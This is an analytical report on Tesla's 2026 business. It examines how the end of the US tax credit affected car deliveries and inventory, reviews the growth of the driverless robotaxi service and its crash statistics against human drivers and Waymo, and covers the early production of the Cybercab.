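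ARK analyst Tasha Keeney has said that robotaxis could eventually bring the cost of ride-hailing down to about 25 cents a mile, as Sri (2026) reported in *Tesla Won’t Be The Only One To Crack Unsupervised Autonomy*. At that fare, a car would need more than 1,000 paid miles a day to bring in the $93,000 a year that ARK's 2031 model implies. At a dollar a mile, it would need about 255, which is demanding but imaginable. ARK's forecast therefore requires fares to stay well above Keeney's 25 cents for years, even though Tesla's rivals would be free to undercut them.

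Tesla says it will have the lowest costs because it makes its own cars and uses fewer sensors. If so, it could make money even if robotaxi rides become a commodity. Black compares this to the claim by Tesla's admirers in 2020 and 2021 that no other company was integrated enough to build good long-range electric cars for $35,000 to $40,000. Some of them, he said, expected Tesla to sell 20 million cars a year by 2030; analysts now expect about 2.8 million.

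Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's case because the company publishes so little data. In March it announced 8.4 billion miles of supervised driving but no total for driverless miles, and it does not report Robotaxi revenue separately. When Langan asked in April for miles per intervention or per accident, Ashok Elluswamy replied, "We track basically all the metrics you mentioned," and gave no figures. He had already cited Tesla's filings with the federal safety regulator as evidence of a clean record. Tesla may want to keep its data from competitors, and the revenue is probably too small to matter yet. But supporters are asking investors to pay in advance for a lead in safety and cost, and Tesla has data that would help prove that lead.

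### Where the two sides disagree on facts

- Did car sales weaken because the tax credit ended, or because buyers were losing interest in Tesla's cars?
- Can Tesla run a safe service without human drivers and expand it quickly?
- Can it build Cybercabs in volume, certify them under federal safety rules and find buyers or passengers for them?
- Can Optimus do work that customers outside Tesla will pay for?
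- Will rides, software and robots earn enough to repay what Tesla is spending on them?
- How much of that success does the share price already assume?

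## Whether the lost tax credit explains Tesla's weak car sales

The loss of the tax credit explains much of Tesla's weak sales in the winter of 2025–26, but not the earlier decline. Tesla's annual deliveries peaked at 1.81 million in 2023, then fell to 1.79 million in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) Q1 2026 deliveries miss expectations at 358,000* (2026). American buyers could claim the credit for all but the last three months of that period. By autumn 2026, a year after the credit ended, Tesla's worldwide deliveries were within about 2% of their quarterly record, mostly because of buyers in other countries.

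### A discount with an end date

The credit let the buyer of a new electric car take up to $7,500 off their federal income tax. Buyers who claimed it on a tax return could save no more than the tax they owed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Vehicle Tax Credits* (2026), so someone who owed $4,000 saved at most $4,000. Buyers could avoid that limit by transferring the credit to the dealer in return for a lower price, since a transferred credit could exceed the buyer's income tax bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Vehicle Tax Credit Transfers to Car Dealers* explains. For many people the credit was in effect a $7,500 discount, nearly a fifth of the price of a $40,000 Model Y.

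Congress had originally set the credit to expire at the end of 2032. Section 70502 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), which became law on 4 July 2025, limited it to cars acquired by 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service reported that the IRS, the federal tax agency, said in August that it would treat a car as acquired once the buyer had paid for it. A buyer who paid in September and collected the car in October could therefore still claim the credit, so some of Tesla's fourth-quarter deliveries probably qualified.

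On Tesla's results call in July 2024, Musk guessed that losing the tax credit would devastate competitors and hurt Tesla slightly, but would probably help Tesla in the long run. A year later, after the law ending the credit was signed, he warned investors that Tesla could have "a few rough quarters", perhaps lasting into the first half of 2026.

### Sales moved forward

The figures below come from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) and, for the last quarter, from the totals Tesla (2026) announced in October. The last inventory figure comes from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Days of inventory are the number of selling days Tesla would need to sell its unsold new cars at that quarter's pace.

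| Quarter | Built | Delivered | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 410,244 | 384,122 | 24 |
| Q3 2025 | 447,450 | 497,099 | 10 |
| Q4 2025 | 434,358 | 418,227 | 15 |
| Q1 2026 | 408,386 | 358,023 | 27 |
| Q2 2026 | 451,758 | 480,126 | 15 |
| Q3 2026 | 464,391 | 486,532 | 11 |

Someone who planned to buy a car in January 2026 but bought it in September 2025, before the tax credit ended, added one sale to the third quarter of 2025 and removed one from the first quarter of 2026. Each purchase pulled forward this way widens the gap between the two quarters by two cars, so a steep fall in sales after the deadline overstates how much demand was permanently lost.

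The rush shows up in American sales of all electric cars. They reached a record 438,487 in the third quarter of 2025, up 40.7% from the previous quarter, according to estimates from Cox Automotive, which tracks the US car market. November sales were just over 70,000, less than half the monthly rate during the rush and more than 40% below November 2024, according to Kelley Blue Book's *As Affluent Households Drive the Auto Market, November New Vehicle Prices Hold* (2025). Tesla's American sales that month were down 22.7% from November 2024.

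Deliveries then jumped by 122,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that increase can't have been the expected recovery from the rush to buy before the credit ended. Tesla sold only about 124,800 cars in the United States that quarter, compared with roughly 180,000 during the rush. The 124,800 figure is based on Cox's count in 金融界's *特斯拉2026年第三季度美国电动汽车销量达14.4万辆，超越其他品牌总和* (2026). Outside the United States, Tesla delivered about 355,000 cars, up from 317,000 in the rush quarter, and it reported record deliveries in South Korea, Japan, Australia and several smaller markets.

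### Why the first quarter looked both better and worse

Tesla delivered 358,023 cars in the first quarter of 2026, 14.4% fewer than in the previous quarter but 6.3% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Electrek noted that the drop from the previous quarter was steeper than Tesla's usual seasonal dip. The obvious reason is that buyers had moved their purchases forward to get the tax credit before it ended. The previous quarter's deliveries also included some cars that buyers had paid for before that deadline.

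The year-on-year rise is weak evidence about demand, because Tesla had delivered only 336,681 cars in the first quarter of 2025. It had stopped its Model Y lines at all four factories to switch to a redesigned version, so it had fewer cars to sell. It was also facing a consumer backlash against Musk. Apart from that quarter, Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter of 2026 were its lowest since mid-2022, according to Energy Connects' *Tesla’s EV Sales Miss Expectations Again in Deepening Slump* (2026).

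Tesla's deliveries fell 2% to 4% short of analysts' average forecast, which was 365,645 in Tesla's own survey, 368,903 in Visible Alpha's and 372,160 in Bloomberg's. The analysts had known about the end of the tax credit for nine months and had been cutting their estimates for weeks, so either they underestimated its effect or something else was also going wrong. Any other problem was probably not production in China, since RTÉ's *Tesla car deliveries fall below Wall Street expectations* (2026) reported that sales of Tesla's China-made cars rose 23.5% from a year earlier.

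### What American sales show

The credit could directly affect only sales in the United States, where Tesla sold 589,160 cars in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended*. That was 36% of its worldwide deliveries.

Comparing the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025 mixes the loss of the credit with the end of the rush to buy before it ended. The third quarter of 2024 is a better starting point, because buyers had the credit then and no reason to hurry. Cox did not publish the numbers marked "about" in the table below, which are calculated from its growth rates and market shares.

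| US electric-car sales | Q3 2024: credit, no deadline | Q3 2025: rush | Q3 2026: no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | about 166,000 | about 180,000 | 144,094 |
| All other makers | about 172,000 | about 258,000 | 118,555 |
| Total | about 338,000 | 438,487 | 262,649 |
| Tesla's share | 49% | 41% | 55% |

Tesla's American sales were 20% lower than during the rush to buy before the credit ended, but only 13% lower than in the ordinary quarter of 2024. The 13% drop is about 22,000 cars a quarter, or between 4% and 5% of what Tesla now delivers worldwide. This is a rough estimate of the lasting effect of losing the credit. It may include sales lost to anger at Musk and newer competing models. But higher petrol prices were pushing Americans towards electric cars in 2026, so losing the credit may have reduced Tesla's sales by more than 22,000 a quarter.

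The Model Y had the smallest percentage drop in American sales, falling about 13% from the quarter when buyers rushed to claim the tax credit, to 99,037. Model 3 sales fell about 24%, to 40,346. Cybertrucks and the discontinued Model S and Model X accounted for several thousand more of the lost sales.

Other carmakers' electric sales fell far more than Tesla's after the tax credit ended. During the rush to buy before it expired, their combined sales rose about 50% from a year earlier, while Tesla's rose 8%. A year later, the other carmakers' combined sales had fallen by more than half. Ford's electric sales dropped 80.2% and Chevrolet's 74.6%. Musk had forecast that losing the credit would hurt competitors more than Tesla, and he was right at least about the established carmakers.

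But electric-car sales can also fall because carmakers offer fewer electric cars. Energy Connects reported that many carmakers put money back into petrol models in response when the Trump administration ended the credit and weakened emissions and fuel-economy rules. Dow (2026), in *Rivian now #2 US EV brand, up from #10*, blamed the big carmakers for refusing to offer the electric cars Americans needed. The whole market's drop of about 40% in a year therefore overstates how much the loss of the credit reduced demand. Tesla's market share also grew partly because rivals left the market.

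Two makers, Rivian and Toyota, sold more electric cars without the credit. Rivian sold 19,239, up 45.7%, and Toyota sold 12,904, up 328% from about 3,000. Both had new electric models, which fits the doubters' complaint that Tesla's models are ageing. But together they gained only about 16,000 sales, while the remaining makers lost about 155,000, so new models seem to have helped individual companies without stopping the market's decline.

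The US electric-car market was growing again by autumn. Sales rose 6.1% from the second quarter to the third, and electric cars' share of new-car sales rose from 5.8% to 6.4%, according to Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). All of the growth came from Tesla, whose sales rose 15% while other companies' sales fell about 3%. In July, Tesla began selling the Model Y L in the United States. This longer version of the Model Y has a third row of seats and partly fills the gap in Tesla's lineup that critics had pointed out. It isn't clear how much of the 15% came from the new version and how much from petrol prices.

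### Older causes, at home and abroad

Chinese competition is a good explanation for Tesla's trouble in much of the world, but not in America, where high tariffs keep Chinese cars out. BYD passed Tesla in 2025 to become the world's largest maker of battery-electric cars. *Tesla's Europe Sales Soar 84%* (McIntyre, 2026) cites figures from the carmakers' association ACEA showing that Tesla's registrations in the European Union rose 69.7% to 198,349 in the first ten months of 2026, while BYD's rose 150.8% to 237,137. BYD's total includes plug-in hybrids, which Tesla doesn't make.

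Sales of China-made Teslas are a poor measure of how Tesla is doing with Chinese buyers, because the Shanghai factory also supplies other countries. Reuters' *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) reports that the factory's exports nearly doubled in July and August, but that competition within China was getting stiffer.

Europe had both a deep slump and a strong recovery, so it is the best place to compare how Musk's politics and the age of the cars affected sales. Reuters attributed the 2025 slump partly to the backlash against him. The Model Y changeover can explain only the early months of that year. In November 2025, long after the factories had restarted, Tesla registered only about 1,600 cars in France. *Registracije Teslinih automobila porasle na većini evropskih tržišta u novembru* (2026), citing French industry figures, reported that Tesla registered 9,211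 a year later, up 478.9%.

Part of that jump came from growth in the electric-car market. French registrations of all battery-electric cars rose 106.4% over the same twelve months and reached 47.1% of new cars, according to Best Selling Cars Blog's *France November 2026* (2026). If Tesla had only kept pace, it would have registered about 3,300 cars. The other 5,900 came from the rise in its share of battery-electric registrations, from under 5% to about 13%.

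Tesla won that share with much the same cars, having added little beyond cheaper versions. Baut (2026), in *Tesla profite à fond du boom de l’électrique en Europe*, warned that the company was still selling almost nothing but the Model Y there. The ageing line-up is unlikely to have been the main cause of the slump, because sales recovered even as the cars grew a year older. Fading anger at Musk is a more likely explanation for the recovery, and the cheaper versions and European purchase incentives must have helped. Registrations don't record why people buy, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Analysts also expect approvals of FSD (Supervised) to help sales in Europe.

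The age of Tesla's lineup matters more as a risk. A company that relies on one model has little else to sell when buyers tire of it. Even in Tesla's good months of 2026, BYD was growing faster.

The latest monthly figures are encouraging but erratic:

- In October Tesla's registrations rose 248% in Sweden, 131% in Norway and 34% in Denmark, while Chinese brands continued to gain share, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Sales Rebound in Multiple European Countries in October* (2026).
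- Across the European Union that month they rose 83.5%, but only to 10,166, about half the average for the year's earlier months.
- In November they rose 110% in Spain, to 3,193, and by smaller percentages in Denmark and Sweden, where Tesla registered about 750 cars each.
- Norway fell by about 30% in November, according to 智通财经's *特斯拉(TSLA.US)欧洲11月销量冷热不均，法国暴增近5倍挪威却大跌三成* (2026).

Norwegians also rushed to buy in late 2025, before a tax increase on more expensive electric cars in January. Norway's November 2026 sales were therefore compared with unusually high sales a year earlier, as were Tesla's third-quarter sales in America.

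### Unsold cars and missing batteries

Tesla built 50,363 more cars than it delivered in the first quarter of 2026. Electrek called this a sign of a "structural" demand problem, since Tesla used to build cars roughly to order. Some of the surplus restocked Tesla's inventory, which had fallen to ten days' worth after the company delivered 49,649 more cars than it built during the rush to buy before the tax credit ended. But by the end of March Tesla had 27 days of inventory, more than it had needed before the rush, so restocking can't explain the whole surplus.

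Tesla calculates its days of supply by dividing unsold new vehicles by the quarter's deliveries and multiplying by 75 selling days, so 27 days means about 129,000 cars. That is well below JPMorgan's estimate of 164,000, perhaps because the bank's method also counted cars that Tesla keeps for its own use.

Tesla delivered 28,368 more cars than it built in the second quarter and 22,141 more in the third, which together almost exactly matched the first quarter's surplus. By the end of September it had 11 days of inventory, or about 71,000 cars. If weak demand had been a lasting problem, the stock should have kept growing unless Tesla cut production, but production rose in both quarters.

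Deep discounts don't seem to be the main reason Tesla's stock of cars cleared. Excluding regulatory credits, automotive revenue was about $42,000 per car delivered in the third quarter, almost the same as a year earlier. FSD subscriptions helped hold that figure up while the average car price fell.

The fall in inventory also makes Tesla's claim about batteries more believable than it was in April. In July Tesla named battery packs as the main limit on building more cars. Its factories had the capacity to make at least 530,000 Model 3s and Model Ys a quarter, but they made 442,936 in the second quarter. Idle capacity could mean too few customers or too few parts, but inventory rarely shrinks when there are too few customers. Tesla also said that its order backlog was the largest since 2023 at the end of June and the largest in four years by October, as 苏 reported. It hasn't given the number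 of orders, so outsiders can check the trend only indirectly, through inventory.

With so few cars left in stock, Tesla will find it hard to deliver many more in the fourth quarter than it builds.

### The sum for 2026

Tesla's deliveries now look very unlikely to fall for a third straight year, as some analysts warned in April that they might. Tesla delivered 1,324,681 vehicles in the first three quarters of 2026, up from 1,217,902 in the same months of 2025, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates*. It needs more than 311,448 in the fourth quarter to beat the 2025 total of 1,636,129 (Tesla, 2026). To fall short of that total, it would have to deliver over 25% fewer vehicles than in the fourth quarter of 2025, when American buyers had just lost the tax credit. Quarterly deliveries stayed above 311,448 even during the factory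 stoppages of early 2025.

Analysts didn't raise their average forecast for the year until late, moving from 1.69 million deliveries in April to 1.65 million in June and 1.82 million by October. The October forecast would slightly beat the 2023 record. Reaching it would take about 495,000 deliveries in the fourth quarter, which is much harder than avoiding a decline. Tesla built only 464,391 cars in the third quarter, so it would have to raise production or reduce its stock further.

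Most of the year's growth also came from one quarter. At the end of September, Tesla was 106,779 cars ahead of the same point in 2025, and the second quarter accounted for 96,004 of those. The first quarter was 21,342 cars ahead of a weak first quarter in 2025. The third was 10,567 behind the same quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to purchase before the tax credit ended.

### The other subsidy Tesla lost

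While deliveries recovered, Tesla's income from regulatory credits kept shrinking. It earned $417 million from them in the third quarter of 2025 and $113 million a year later. Other carmakers buy these credits when they miss emissions or fuel-economy standards, so the price depends on how much missing a standard costs them. The law that ended the tax credit also cut the fines for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero, which left carmakers little reason to buy credits for those standards.

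Tesla's income from selling credits to other carmakers rose to $542 million in the last quarter of 2025, then fell to $380 million, $146 million and $113 million. Contracts signed before the rules changed probably delayed the decline. Tesla can still sell credits under rules elsewhere, including Europe's.

Almost all of the lost income would have been profit. Tesla's operating profit fell from $1,624 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $718 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the missing credits account for about a third of that fall.

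## Whether Tesla can run and expand a service without human drivers

By early December 2026 Tesla was running taxis with no staff aboard in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Their average weekly mileage grew more than fourfold between August and mid-October. But nearly four-fifths of that driving was in Austin, and Tesla has taken much longer to reach other places than it said it would.

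### From safety monitors to empty cars

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but most of the Austin cars still had one in April. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them.

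Dallas and Houston followed in April, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, all without monitors. The seventh market is the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still sits at the wheel. Waymo and Zoox can offer paid driverless rides in California, but Tesla can't.

In July Tesla was preparing to open in Phoenix and Las Vegas. In mid-October its service still covered seven cities. Its announcements in early December were about places where it already operated. It extended the Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and said Cybercabs would join the Miami service on 10 December.

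The size of the fleet is less certain. Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, including the Bay Area cars with drivers.

Most of the newer cars are Cybercabs. Tesla had registered 1,107 of them in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders can't have noticed every car, so the working fleet is probably between the two figures. Tesla registered 285 of the cars on 26 November alone and may not have put those into service yet.

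Outside Austin, the service can have few cars for the area it covers. Tesla had 34 cars in Houston when it widened its service area there in October, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

### Forecasts and outcomes

Musk has been predicting large robotaxi fleets since 2019. In 2025 he said the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. That autumn, Tesla aimed to reach 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by year-end, CBT News reported.

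| Target | Set in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | None |
| Half the US population by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Parts of Austin and the Bay Area |
| 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Two |
| Seven more metropolitan areas in the first half of 2026 | Early 2026 | Two by the end of June, three more in July |
| Driverless service in about a dozen states by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Two states by early December |

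Tesla came closest to meeting its schedule in Florida, where it opened a few weeks late. To meet the target it set in April, it would have to open in about ten more states by the end of the year. It is also short of Dan Ives's forecast of more than 30 cities in 2026.

Tesla made its 2019 forecast before the service existed. Its later forecasts are harder to excuse, because Tesla was already carrying passengers and the deadlines were only months away. Investors have good reason to doubt any date Tesla gives for launching the service in new places.

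### Why Tesla held back

On the April results call, Musk said the limit on expansion was "rigorous validation", meaning checks that the cars are safe in each new place. A shareholder had asked why Tesla didn't deploy thousands of vehicles to finish those checks sooner. Ashok Elluswamy replied that Tesla was enlarging its own test fleet and using measurements from customers' cars.

He was also working on failures that hurt nobody, such as a taxi getting stuck and blocking a junction, or dropping its passenger in slightly the wrong place. These failures are a nuisance in a fleet of a dozen cars, but at the same rate across thousands of cars they would obstruct traffic every day and require many remote staff to resolve.

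In July Musk gave a more political reason for caution. He said that if a Robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down at once. His fear is reasonable. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the service a year later.

Tesla was also waiting for better software. In April Musk called version 14.3 "the last piece of the puzzle" for unsupervised driving, but he expected version 15, a complete overhaul, to be considerably safer. He hoped to have it by the end of the year. By July, according to Elluswamy, the taxis were running early builds of version 15 that included about 40% of the planned improvements.

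Mileage rose sharply soon afterwards, so the explanation is believable. But Tesla also had many more cars by then, and without figures on how often staff have to step in, outsiders can't separate the effect of the software from that of the larger fleet.

### Paid miles and driverless miles

Paid Robotaxi miles had reached about 2.5 million, according to a chart in Tesla's July slides. A Tesla employee was in the car for most of those miles, and only 380,000, or 15%, were unsupervised.

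The distance driven without supervision then grew quickly. Tesla announced on 3 September that the total had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of September it was about 2 million miles (nearly 3.2 million kilometres), as 苏 reported from Tesla's third-quarter results. By 18 October it was about 3.1 million miles (4.99 million kilometres), according to Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, summarised in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026).

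| Date in 2026 | Total unsupervised miles | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | about 100,000 |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million | about 260,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | about 430,000 |

This is growth of about 20% a week. In July Elluswamy forecast that double-digit weekly growth would continue for the rest of the year, so Tesla has predicted its mileage much more accurately than where it would operate.

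The growth came mainly from Austin. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove 438,000 unsupervised miles there in the week to 18 October, and 558,000 across the whole network in its best week. That leaves about 120,000 miles for the other five driverless cities combined. Tesla has shown that it can enter a city with little preparation, as Elluswamy argues, but by October it had built a sizeable service only in Austin.

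On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari noted that Tesla had not made clear whether this included supervised driving. If the total excluded supervised driving, weekly mileage must have kept growing by about 18% after mid-October, close to the earlier trend. If it included supervised driving, the roughly two million supervised miles from before July would account for much of the gap, and growth could have been slower. Both readings are plausible, so 3.1 million is the last total that is safe to treat as driverless.

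### What 380,000 miles can prove

Elluswamy said in July that the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had involved "zero notable incidents". Even if he is right that Tesla caused no crashes over that distance, the record doesn't establish how often the cars would crash over a longer one.

If crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually treat a clean record as ruling out any crash rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the highest rate compatible with the record is 3 crashes per 380,000 miles, or about one per 127,000 miles.

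Human drivers do better than that. They have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 when estimated unreported crashes are included, according to Electrek. Tesla's own benchmark is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Musk puts road deaths at 30,000 to 40,000 a year, which is roughly one per 100 million miles, given that Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year.

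| Human benchmark | Chance of a clean record over 380,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 47% | 1.5 million |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles | 19% | 690,000 |
| One crash of any kind per 200,000 miles | 15% | 600,000 |
| One death per 100 million miles | 99.6% | 300 million |

Live in the Future ran the same kind of test with a different benchmark and found that a human driver had a 34.8% chance of matching Tesla's record. It estimated that Tesla needed nearly three times as many miles.

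Even these requirements are too lenient if the record covers only crashes that Tesla caused, because the human rates also include drivers hit by someone else. Usually only one driver is mainly to blame in a two-car collision, so a fair human benchmark for at-fault crashes would be about half as high, and Tesla would need about twice the distance. A single at-fault crash would also raise the requirement in the first row from 1.5 million miles to about 2.4 million.

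Tesla passed most of these distances during the autumn, but not the 300 million miles needed to assess deaths. Driving that far would take ten years at 558,000 miles a week, or about ten months if mileage kept growing by 10% a week.

### What Tesla reported to the regulator

Tesla has reported Robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, as companies that run automated cars must do. The reports include scrapes at walking pace and cases in which another driver hit a stopped Robotaxi.

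While monitors were still aboard, Tesla's robotaxis appeared to crash more often than human drivers. Bloomberg counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). That was four times the rate in Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions. Electrek compared an earlier set of filings with police-reported crashes and found a rate nine times as high.

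Most of these crashes were minor. Of the 17 by March, 13 involved only property damage, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Two caused minor injuries, one of which needed hospital treatment. Basenor counted six crashes in which Tesla's system was wholly or partly at fault.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) covers the later filings. The newsletter is strongly critical of Tesla but gives monthly counts. It lists 43 Robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them in cars without a monitor. These driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. The May start supports Elluswamy's statement in April that there had been no incidents, if he meant unsupervised driving.

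The driverless cars seem to have improved per mile, although Motorhead presents their record as worsening. They had nine crashes in roughly 450,000 miles by the end of July, or one per 50,000 miles, and 15 in about 1.5 million miles over the next two months, or one per 100,000. With so few crashes, the improvement could be chance, and late filings could still add to September's count.

Over the whole period, the driverless cars had one reported crash per 83,000 miles. This is more than twice the estimated human rate for crashes of every kind, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But a robotaxi company reports small bumps that a private driver would forget, so the comparison probably makes Tesla look worse than it is.

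Tesla's remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes in the filings. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing monitors. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Other companies' remote staff advise the car, which then drives itself. Motorhead concedes that remote driving doesn't disqualify Tesla's system from Level 4. But a person still does some of the hardest driving and has to judge the surroundings from a distance. Tesla hasn't published how many remote drivers it needs per hundred cars, which will affect both safety and cost.

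Tesla has been slow to disclose details of its crashes. In February it was still withholding every crash narrative as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox and two other companies described their crashes, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla had also waited five months to add an injury and a hospital visit to its report of a July 2025 crash. By November, Motorhead could use at least some of the narratives.

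Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The details are less alarming than the total. Four crashes happened at about 5 mph or less while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, and the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

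Crash counts also leave out bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and submitted three videos. On 9 October the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA has made no finding, and its notice lists no crashes or injuries.

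### The October safety report

Tesla's best evidence is its 22 October report, which records no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

By the same formula, a fleet with the same injury rate as human drivers would cover that distance without an injury about once in 8,000 tries. For airbag deployments, the figure is one in 55. Both results are far stronger than July's.

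Tesla's estimate for human drivers, four airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles, looks fair. That is 1.3 per million miles, which falls between the human benchmarks Waymo has used for its cities overall (1.12) and for Austin (2.07).

The count of zero injuries is less certain. Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have left it out because it happened outside passenger service, or Motorhead may have counted a test car as driverless. One injury would not change the result much, since a fleet with the same injury rate as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of one injury or none. But the count could still rise, because Tesla published the report four days after the period ended and has previously added an injury to its records months late.

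The cars also had the advantage of driving only where Tesla chose, often in outlying areas, and only from 6 a.m. to midnight, which avoided the hours when drunk drivers are most common. A human benchmark for the same streets and hours might be lower. A record of no injury crashes would still be statistically significant unless that benchmark were as low as about a third of Tesla's figure, which would reduce the expected number of injury crashes from nine to three.

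Driverless Teslas probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the routes they serve. They haven't yet driven enough miles to judge whether the same is true of serious injuries.

### How far ahead Waymo is

In October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's 438,000 miles in Austin in its best week passed Waymo's 406,000 a week there. Lambert pointed out that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends.

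| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week, Austin | 438,000 (mid-October) | 406,000 (April to June average) |
| Driverless miles a week, all cities | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) | 3.9 million (April to June average) |
| Total driverless miles | 3.1 million (18 October) | 271.3 million (end of June) |

Waymo's Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles services each drove farther in a week than Tesla's entire network. In Texas, where Tesla has most of its cars, its fleet may have become larger than Waymo's. Tesla now has more Cybercabs registered in the state than the 577 vehicles Waymo listed in May, though it may not have that many on the road.

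Tesla is growing faster than Waymo, from a smaller base. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, as Kothari noted, and another year to drive the next 10 million. If Tesla's 10 million miles are all driverless, it averaged more than a million a week from mid-October to early December. That is about a quarter of Waymo's weekly mileage in the spring.

Waymo's lead over Tesla is larger in safety evidence than in mileage. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three such crashes instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. Over Tesla's 3.1 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one crash that serious.

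Waymo compiles these comparisons itself, but it publishes the data by city so that others can check them. An earlier edition broke injury crashes down by type. Waymo had 10 at junctions, 96% fewer than the 262 human drivers would have had. It had 57 rear-end crashes, only 44% fewer than human drivers would have had. A careful driverless car can avoid turning into traffic, but it can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind. Elluswamy can fairly make the same point about Tesla's early crashes.

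Waymo has been more careful about small samples, however. In another early edition, it reported no airbag deployments in its own vehicles in Austin, but it left the city out of its comparison with human drivers because it had not yet driven far enough there for the result to be statistically significant.

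## Whether the Cybercab can be built, certified and sold in large numbers

Tesla's driverless service increasingly depends on Cybercabs, which Tesla is still learning to build and which federal regulators may still find illegal. By early December Tesla had probably built 1,200 to 2,000 of them, about as many as the factory line could build in a week at its listed capacity.

### A new car on a new line

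The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla designed it to be built by what it calls the "unboxed" process, which it presented to investors in 2023. On an ordinary line, workers weld a complete body shell, paint it, and then fit the seats, wiring and dashboard through the door openings. In the unboxed process, they finish the front, rear, sides and floor separately and join them near the end. This lets more people and robots work on the car at once, and Tesla expects it to make the factory smaller and cheaper. No carmaker had used the method for volume production before.

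On Tesla's April call, Musk told investors to expect "a stretched out S-curve", meaning output that stays low for a long time, climbs steeply and then levels off. He blamed the "completely new supply chain". A restyled Model Y can use thousands of parts that suppliers already make, but the Cybercab needs new parts, and one late part can stop the whole line.

Production of a new car starts slowly and then rises steeply because one missing part can stop the line. Suppose a car needs 1,000 new parts, and each has a 99.9% chance of being ready on a given day. The chance that all of them are ready is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the line is idle on nearly two days out of three. If the suppliers improve to 99.99%, the line runs nine days out of ten. Factories keep spare parts to reduce these stoppages, but a new line has few.

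### What Tesla promised and what it built

In October 2025 Tesla listed the Cybercab line as under construction. In April 2026 the *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed it as in "Pilot Production" and described the car as on schedule for volume production that year. In July Tesla wrote that the Semi, its electric lorry, and the Megapack 3 "remain on schedule for production starting in 2026". That sentence no longer included the Cybercab or specified "volume" production.

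Tesla may have dropped the Cybercab from the list of products waiting to start production simply because production had begun, as it announced in the same report. But it gave no new date for volume production.

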